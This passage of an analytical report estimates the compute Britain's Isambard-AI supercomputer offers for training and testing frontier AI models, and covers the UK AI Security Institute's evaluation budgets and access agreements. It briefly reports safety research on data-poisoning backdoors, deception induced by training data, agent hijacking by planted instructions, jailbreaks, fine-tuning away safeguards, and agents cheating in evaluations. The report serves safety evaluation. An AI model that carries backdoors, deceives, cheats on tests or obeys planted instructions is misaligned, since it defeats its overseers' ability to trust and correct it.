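| Gateway | First-time users, testing of methods | 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 3.7 hours | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the fund supports | 1,000,000 | 7.6 days | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| AI Open Access | Research in government priority areas | 1,400,000 | 10.7 days | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

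GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so only the two larger awards would be enough to train a model on that scale. A typical project gets much less than the maximum. At 90 per cent of capacity, Isambard-AI supplies about 43 million GPU-hours a year. The University of Bristol counts around 1,000 projects in the first year, so the average is about 43,000 GPU-hours each, or about a fifth of the compute needed to train GPT-3.

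Every call for access has had more applicants than the machine could serve. An official evaluation by the consultants London Economics, which Salmon summarises, found that capacity had met demand during the early period it studied, but with signs that this was ending as the Sovereign AI fund's companies took up their allocations.

Before Isambard-AI was built, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised its new testing body "priority access" to the national AI computers. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms, lists AI safety research as one of the machine's purposes and the taskforce that became AISI as one of its users. The terms originally ruled out commercial use, but companies now take a quarter of the machine's time.

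The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further and guaranteed AISI a "dedicated track", with AISI deciding how to use the capacity. But none of these documents gives AISI's share as a percentage or as a number of chips or hours. Olson's split between academics and companies doesn't show the share either, because it has no separate category for government. AISI's share may be small, or the operator may count it as research.

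Even one per cent of Isambard-AI would be useful. That is about 54 chips, or 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-3 twice. When AISI tests a closed model through an API, most of the computation runs on the developer's chips, so AISI's share of Isambard-AI limits its own experiments more than its tests of commercial products.

The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) reports that AISI has used Isambard-AI since the pilot phase, for work ranging from day-to-day coding to large-scale training. In one project, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many malicious documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor. The University of Bristol reports that about 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Most researchers had assumed that larger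 models would need proportionally more.

In another project, the research group Geodesic worked with AISI to test whether stories about deceptive machines make a model more deceptive. They trained models from scratch on data that included invented news, papers and fiction about AI. Negative portrayals increased misaligned behaviour such as deception. Positive ones reduced it, and the effect was strong even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. Neither experiment is possible through an API, because researchers have to control the training data from the start. Both used models far below the frontier, so they don't by themselves show that the results hold for much larger ones.

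### Models trained on public machines

BLOOM, released in 2022, was the first large language model trained on a public machine to attract wide attention. The company Hugging Face coordinated the more than 1,000 researchers who trained it on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. Its training used 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips.

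The training formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for BLOOM, slightly more than for GPT-3 two years earlier. On a broad set of English tests, BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3 and worse than newer company models. Three months before BLOOM, Google had published its PaLM model, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over six times as much.

Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, is a better guide to what public machines can do now. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 per cent of them in languages other than English. The training used up to 4,096 GH200 chips of the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Isambard-AI has a third more of the same chips than the Apertus run used.

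Apertus has the same number of parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as many tokens, so the two can be compared unusually closely. Before either was trained to follow instructions, they scored about the same on a set of general language-understanding tests. But Apertus came out 14 months after Llama, and it was well behind the best open-weight models of its own time in mathematics and programming. A public team could evidently carry out a large training run competently, but it had more difficulty with the later stages of training, on which companies had come to spend much more effort.

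Training Apertus took about 16 times as much computation as training BLOOM, but the gap between public efforts and the leading company also grew. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 80 times as much as Apertus.

Isambard-AI's users have trained smaller or more specialised models. A team at University College London has used over half a million GPU-hours on language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that the London start-up Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours for a programming model. At 40 per cent utilisation, that allocation supplies 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train BLOOM.

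In one of Isambard-AI's best-known projects, the company Prima Mente is studying dementia with Pleiades 2, which the University of Bristol describes as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 80 trillion tokens with access to a million GPU-hours. If the model used every parameter for every token, training would need 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times what a million GPU-hours supply at 40 per cent utilisation. The figures could fit a model that used only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so they do not show that Isambard-AI can train a conventional 100-billion-parameter model in a million GPU-hours.

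### How long a frontier model would take

A model the size of Apertus takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one team had the whole of Isambard-AI at 40 per cent utilisation, the time would be:

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5,448 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 34 days

This is optimistic, because the Apertus team's chips ran at about 30 per cent of their peak. The team estimated that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions and other overheads. The same number of GPU-hours would occupy Isambard-AI for about 68 days. Even at 40 per cent utilisation, the run needs 4.4 million GPU-hours, three times the largest award open to researchers. So Britain has the hardware to train a model like Apertus, but only if the government gives one project the whole machine for one or two months.

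A training run on the scale of Grok 4's would take Isambard-AI 7.4 years at 40 per cent utilisation. The grant pays for five years of operation, with an option for a sixth. If the machine spent all five years on this run and was available 90 per cent of the time, it would supply about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 60 per cent of the compute required. Training at 8 bits could at best halve the time.

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so figures for 2026 have to be projections. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold each year after Grok 4, one in mid-2026 would have taken 2 × 10²⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is consistent with the size of Prometheus, the largest known data centre, which would supply about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if all of it ran for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Isambard-AI would need 29 to 37 years to complete a run of the projected size.

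That projection could be too high for any particular model. The newest model isn't always the largest, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Developers have also moved much of their computing power to experiments and running their products. But even a training run several times smaller would take Isambard-AI longer than its funded life.

A stronger objection to these sums is that a government could build a model as capable as Grok 4 without repeating xAI's calculation, because training methods keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to an eighth after two years, and Isambard-AI could then reach the level of Grok 4 in 11 months. But the leading models would also have had two more years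 to improve. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, and it assumes that the government's engineers know the improved methods, many of which companies now keep secret.

### Renting the chips instead

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. H100s commonly rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025 and early 2026, so the run would cost $700 million to just over $1 billion. The projected run for mid-2026 would cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion at the same rates. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a tenant who could choose any hardware might pay less.

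A large government could afford either sum. The British government has committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, and the smaller run would cost between a quarter and two-fifths of that. Finding the chips would be harder, because finishing in three months would require about 160,000 H100s in one connected cluster, nearly the size of Colossus in early 2025.

For steady work, owning chips is cheaper than renting them. If Isambard-AI costs £300 million over five or six years and is busy 90 per cent of the time, each GPU-hour costs £1.15 to £1.40, or roughly $1.55 to $1.85. That compares well with market rental prices, though £300 million was a minimum and the chips will be old by the end. If the machine were busy only half as much, each hour of use would cost twice as much and owning would no longer be cheaper.

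This matters for testing because the work comes in bursts. A testing body may need many chips when an important model comes out and few the week after, so a machine of its own would often stand idle. On a shared machine like Isambard-AI, researchers use the spare capacity, but the testers need the right to jump the queue. Rented chips suit bursts best, if the provider has enough available and the tests involve nothing too sensitive for a commercial data centre. Prima Mente's project depended on publicly owned British hardware because it uses patients' records, and the problem would be more serious for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The government plans to use public supercomputers for large training runs and rented cloud capacity for peaks in demand.

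### What the money would not buy

A government with a billion dollars' worth of chips would still need training data. The Apertus team used only publicly available text and removed material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including text collected before the objection. A public body could hardly do otherwise. Companies supplement public text with licensed archives, customer usage records, and problems they pay specialists to write.

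Many of the methods are secret as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, and other leading companies have become similarly guarded. Published research is enough to build a good model of the previous generation, as Apertus showed. It helps less with the later stages of training, in which a model practises long tasks and learns from the results. Those stages produced much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, and they are where Apertus was weakest.

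The price of the final run also excludes the experiments that make it possible. Developers test data mixtures, model designs and training settings at small scale, then at larger scale, and discard most of them. Epoch AI estimated that most of the research computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went on experiments and unreleased models, rather than on the final training runs of models it released. A government that rented only enough chips for one run would risk all the money on its first attempt.

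Public machines also need people who can run them. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), which offered the first large allocations on Isambard-AI, asked applicants for evidence that computing power, "not expertise", was holding back their progress. This was a sensible way to choose among research groups, but it meant the government was relying on universities to have the expertise already. Few university researchers have managed a run across tens of thousands of chips, and most people with that experience work for the companies whose models the government wants to check.

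### Testing open-weight models

Downloading a model close to the frontier costs a government far less than training one. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, or of models not far behind them, so a public tester can get the deepest kind of access for the price of the chips needed to run the models.

Running a model with a trillion parameters takes only a small part of Isambard-AI. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Each of the machine's 1,362 nodes has four superchips and 864 gigabytes of memory. The fast memory on the graphics chips makes up 384 gigabytes of that, so three nodes can hold the model. If the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and the chips run at only 10 per cent of their peak speed, a billion tokens take about 280 GPU-hours. At that rate, the smallest award on the machine would cover 35 billion tokens.

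Fine-tuning needs more memory because the machine must also store the values used to calculate each change to the weights. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes for the same model, which requires 42 nodes, or 3 per cent of Isambard-AI. A testing body with a modest share of the machine and staff with the right skills could therefore remove the safeguards from one of the largest open-weight models and measure what the model can do without them.

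The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, published its first major evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

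CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack software agents running the models by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models CAISI used for comparison.

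The Department of Commerce has an interest in the success of American companies, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But because the weights are public, other laboratories can repeat the tests, which they could not do if CAISI had tested a private version of a closed model. The scores are out of date because DeepSeek and its competitors have since released much stronger models.

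More recently, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a similar estimate of five to seven months from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who expected open models to match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months.

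These figures cover one field, and the gap may be wider in others. But if they are roughly right, a government that lost all cooperation from American developers could still examine cyber abilities like those of the most advanced closed models about half a year after they appeared. Isambard-AI would have needed decades to train a model on the scale projected for mid-2026, so trying to replicate frontier models for this purpose is a poor use of public money.

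A test half a year later comes too late to influence the release of the closed model, and people may already have misused the ability by the time the government can study it. The delay is less of a problem for judging how dangerous an ability becomes once anyone can have it without safeguards, because the open-weight model makes that possible and is therefore the right one to test.

Findings from an open-weight model apply only partly to a closed one. Two models with similar programming scores can both help an attacker write malicious software, so testing the open model's capabilities gives some indication of what the closed one could do. Safeguards and tendencies to misbehave depend much more on how each company trained its model. In CAISI's tests, the models' resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks differed far more than their abilities did, so nobody could have learned how well OpenAI's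 protections worked by testing DeepSeek's weights.

The fallback also depends on companies that have no obligation to the testing governments. Meta was the leading publisher of open weights in 2024, and by 2026 British officials were measuring the gap with Chinese models. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing too, governments could keep using copies they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

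## How much computing an evaluation needs, from the AI Security Institute's 2026 study

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, steps, time or money a model can use on each attempt at a task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. In two 2026 studies, AISI found that common limits had become too low to show what the newest models could do. Higher limits make testing more expensive and reduce how much of it a government could do on its own machine.

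### The March study of cyber tasks

AISI ran the earlier study with the security company Irregular and published it in March as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Until late 2025, a bigger computing budget rarely changed a result, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular gave private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When a model's context (the text it can take in at once) filled up, a tool condensed the earlier history so the model could continue.

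The newer models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On hard tasks, a modestly higher score can therefore require a much larger budget.

Single attempts were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to nearly $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

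Irregular proposed choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for many attempts to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. Its lowest value is a good guide to what an attack would cost a criminal, but a tester who stops at that budget could miss the late solutions that made the larger budget worthwhile.

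The March study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI warned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

AISI extended the work to other subjects in July, in *More compute, more capability*. Most of the detail is in a June paper by AISI researchers, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results for an overlapping set of models on two cyber benchmarks.

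On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of those attempts, the software reported whether the model's answer was correct, and the model could try again if it was wrong. In the other five, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same one. The table compares AISI's token limits with the largest budgets that other evaluators typically used.

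| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget, upper end (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
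| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking tasks | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given |

In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25 per cent. The software gains in the table are much smaller because they are measured from higher starting budgets. Some evaluators already allowed 7 million or even 16 million tokens for software tasks, and most of the improvement comes below those budgets, so a tester still using 1 million would miss it.

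Readers often can't tell what token limit an evaluator used. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks did not state one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of TerminalBench, found a related problem with time limits. When its researchers gave agents up to 32 times the original time, most of the difference between two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) disappeared, so the slower harness had mainly needed more time.

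Longer attempts did not help on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. But McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated answers raised HealthBench results by 14 points. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counted the best answer in each attempt. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a patient would not know which to trust.

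On the Cyber CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower limits on what they can do. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Time horizons

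A time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. The evaluation group METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays experts to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how success declines as tasks get longer:

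chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b controls how steeply success declines as t increases. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, and is a quarter of h when b is 1.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clearer goals than ordinary work.

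AISI uses the 80 per cent horizon for cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For that estimate, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. In July, it found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

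The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The news site The Decoder, reporting on the July study, gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Even 91 days is well under the earlier estimate of 4.7 months, probably because that estimate left out two unusually strong models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

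Lyptus Research found a similar effect with its own cyber tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had experts' actual working times for just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, AISI said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon. Its July estimate used a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when the data don't constrain them well. The larger budget clearly improved results, but the size of the new horizon depends partly on the statistical method.

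METR has the same difficulty and considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It typically has only about four human attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

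### How tokens rise with the length of a task

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)ᵏ

The exponent k was roughly between 0.7 and 1.0. If k is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if k is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

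AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These round numbers rise faster than the fitted law predicts. Even if k is 1, the law predicts that an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a 40-hour task only 40 times as many as an hour-long one.

One example also suggests that billions of tokens is a high estimate for a week's work. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which a model rebuilds a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit almost perfectly for $251. Epoch AI thinks the work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of earlier Opus models at about 85 cents per million tokens in long cyber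 runs. At that price, $251 would buy about 300 million tokens.

The power law describes the fewest tokens needed to succeed at each task, so a tester who wants to see most of what a model can do has to allow more. One billion tokens is a reasonable limit for a week-long task.

### A worked example

Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, use at most about 18 billion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The whole of Isambard-AI, running at 10 per cent utilisation, could do this in under two hours.

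A much more ambitious evaluation might have 100 week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt. That is a trillion tokens. At two operations per active parameter, the same model would need:

10¹² × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

On Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, again at 10 per cent utilisation, the time would be:

2 × 10²³ ÷ (5,448 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 370,000 seconds ≈ 4.3 days

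This evaluation would take about two-thirds as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but only 1/2,500 as much as the estimate for Grok 4 and about 1/10,000 as much as the training run projected for mid-2026.

Evaluators already allow this many tokens. For its MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each, with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, the total would be 900 billion tokens.

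The calculation leaves out the extra work of handling long texts, which comes from comparing each new token with the earlier ones in the model's context. AISI let the context reach 130,000 tokens before condensing it. At that length, a model built like Llama 3.1 70B does about 2.4 times as much arithmetic for these comparisons as it does with its parameters. Some newer designs need much less.

Caching reduces the computing needed. An agent's history goes back into the model at every step, but a server can store most of the earlier calculations instead of repeating them. Token counts often include this repeated text. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave four agent systems 100 million tokens per task, counts cached input in its totals. If nine-tenths of the trillion tokens were cached, the calculation would take about ten hours instead of four days.

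The stored calculations for 130,000 tokens also take up about 43 gigabytes for the Llama design at 16 bits, over half the memory of an H100. This limits how many attempts can run at once and is one reason for assuming only 10 per cent utilisation. The sum also leaves out attempts that a tester has to repeat after a crash or a faulty task.

The table shows what the same trillion tokens would cost at the API rates AISI reported in July 2026. It scales up AISI's figures for a 100-million-token cyber run.

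| Model | 100 million tokens | One trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $850,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $11,900 |

These totals assume that longer runs have the same mix of new and cached tokens. The newest closed models may also cost more.

The evaluation takes about 560,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. At the ownership rates worked out earlier, that would cost roughly $870,000 to $1 million, more than the API bill for any of these models. A commercial provider probably caches more text and keeps its chips busier than assumed in the calculation, so the four-day estimate may well be too high.

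### Can a public machine keep up?

A public machine can therefore handle a very large evaluation if the government has the weights and enough time on it. The evaluation would take AISI 14 months with 1 per cent of Isambard-AI and six weeks with 10 per cent. AISI would need over 60 per cent of the machine to finish within a week, about as long as outside evaluators had with some Claude models before release.

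Evaluating a model with a trillion active parameters would occupy the whole machine for 43 days. Allowing 10 billion tokens per attempt instead would also take 43 days, and making both changes would take 14 months.

Evaluations will also need more compute if testers keep using tasks near the limit of what models can do. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the power law implies that the tokens needed grow 3.5- to 6-fold each year. Training compute is growing at a similar rate, so testing could remain a tiny fraction of it and still outgrow a machine with fixed capacity. On such a machine, the four-day evaluation would take two to four weeks after one year and about two to five months after two.

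With July's doubling times of 40 to 50 days, the computing an evaluation needs would grow roughly 35- to 560-fold in a year. That growth is unlikely to last, partly because nobody has a set of sufficiently long tasks with reliable measurements of how long humans take to complete them. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks.

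More chips can't always make an evaluation finish sooner, because an agent has to complete each step before it starts the next. According to Epoch AI, one MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. A tester with a week of access could not finish that attempt, however many chips they had. Running shorter attempts in parallel is a poor substitute on this kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same budget into ten attempts raised software and mathematics results by only 3 to 6 points on average, and some of the newest models did worse.

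Staff time is another limit, even when chips can produce a trillion tokens in a few days. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up the model, restart broken runs and check whether the agent cheated. In a July post, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

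The condition about weights rules out most closed models, which AISI tests through voluntary agreements with developers. If a developer withdraws access, a public machine can't replace it.

A government could instead give an older open-weight model more tokens to make up for its weaker training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computing in use to match the original's performance. In the worked example, that means 107 days on Isambard-AI instead of four. MIRI also found that performance stops improving after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens. Extra tokens can narrow the gap with a closed model, but they are unlikely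 to eliminate it on the hardest tasks.

### What red-teaming adds

Fine-tuning takes little arithmetic. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 42 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At 16 bytes per parameter, it also needs 1,600 gigabytes of memory, which five of Isambard-AI's nodes can supply. Testing the altered model takes far more computing. A red team that made ten versions and ran the full evaluation on each would need all of Isambard-AI for about six weeks.

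In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked as a safeguard, but AISI found that it would not necessarily remain effective after fine-tuning. Attackers can download such a model and fine-tune it, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it too.

Searching for rare failures can take much more computing. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen:

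attempts ≈ 3 ÷ probability of failure

With 1,000 tokens per attempt, the search takes about 17 GPU-hours on the example model. With 10 million, it takes 1.3 days on all of Isambard-AI, and with a billion, it takes over four months. A public machine can therefore search thoroughly for rare failures in short conversations, but not in week-long tasks.

Automated searches, including those that use gradients, let red teams find more failures with the same amount of computing than they would by repeating one input. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

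### Ways to save computing

AISI has built a tool called optstop to reduce wasted runs. *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators normally fix the number of runs in advance, so they may keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. The tool plugs into Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a general feature Inspect already has for skipping tasks or repeats based on earlier results.

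Pilditch (2026) describes the method in *Knowing When to Stop*. After each result, optstop updates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score. It can stop testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when that range is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. A tester might require a 97 per cent credible interval no wider than 5 percentage points. If the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop treats the range as five times as wide to avoid stopping before a rare but important success.

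Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, nearly all with 2,000 planned runs. It would have cut the number of runs by 57 to 97 per cent, and by 81 per cent on average, while scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests used short questions and writing tasks, and most of the question tests used old models such as GPT-4o. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger optstop's protection for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately.

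The savings could be smaller for long agent tasks. The worked example has only 1,000 runs, and AISI expects optstop to remove a smaller share when fewer runs are planned. If it still saved 57 per cent, the four days would fall to just under two. Optstop reduces the number of runs but doesn't shorten them, so it would not help with a single run that lasts 19 days.

Other methods run only the most informative tasks for each model. Pilditch cites work that cut the number of tasks by up to 90 per cent this way. These methods usually need a bank of tasks whose difficulty evaluators have already measured. Such a bank may not exist for a new or dangerous ability.

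AISI is also trying to predict how models will perform with large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. In the cyber tests, success rose steadily with the logarithm of the tokens, so a tester could fit a line to results at 1 million, 3 million and 10 million tokens and extend it to 100 million. The prediction would fail if the model stopped improving between 10 million and 100 million. AISI is therefore working on "minimum informative budgets", which a tester would find by raising the token limit until a higher limit no longer helps the model solve harder tasks.

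## Britain's access to frontier models by agreement, and its interruptions in 2026

AISI can usually get the chips to test a closed model, but it can't start until the developer agrees to share it, which no British law requires. AISI gained access through summit promises, written agreements and a reputation for useful work. In June and again in September 2026, decisions made in the United States interrupted that access or threatened to.

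### From the Bletchley summit to signed agreements

Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, later recalled on its website that the British government's technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. The government launched AISI that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to cooperate on testing models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not specify how much access testers would get or how long a test would last.

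AISI hired researchers faster than it gained access to models. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from early 2024, reports two dozen researchers, and by May it had more than 30. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but Politico reported two months later that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

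In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. According to the index of posts on the AISI blog, they reported their first joint results later that year, from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

The written agreements with developers came later still. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's then director (Beaumont, 2025), describes those in place by December 2025. AISI added an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026.

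| Developer | Date | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | Work with AISI, as part of a wider memorandum with the government |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Work with AISI, as part of a wider memorandum with the government |
| Cohere | 2025 | Work with AISI, as part of a wider memorandum with the government |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Shared data, joint publications and alignment research |
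| Microsoft | May 2026 | Evaluation of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, research on societal resilience |

These are statements of intent, and a developer that withholds a model breaks no contract. Beaumont says companies keep taking part because AISI's evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and concerned with real risks. Developers also benefit because AISI finds weaknesses that they can fix before criminals discover them.

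AISI is well funded for a testing body. The government gave its predecessor, a taskforce, £100 million in 2023. According to AISI's more recent recruitment notices, it has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That budget is slightly more than Isambard-AI costs in a year. At the API prices AISI reported, the trillion-token evaluation discussed earlier would cost at most about 1 per cent of AISI's annual budget.

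### What developers share, and what AISI publishes

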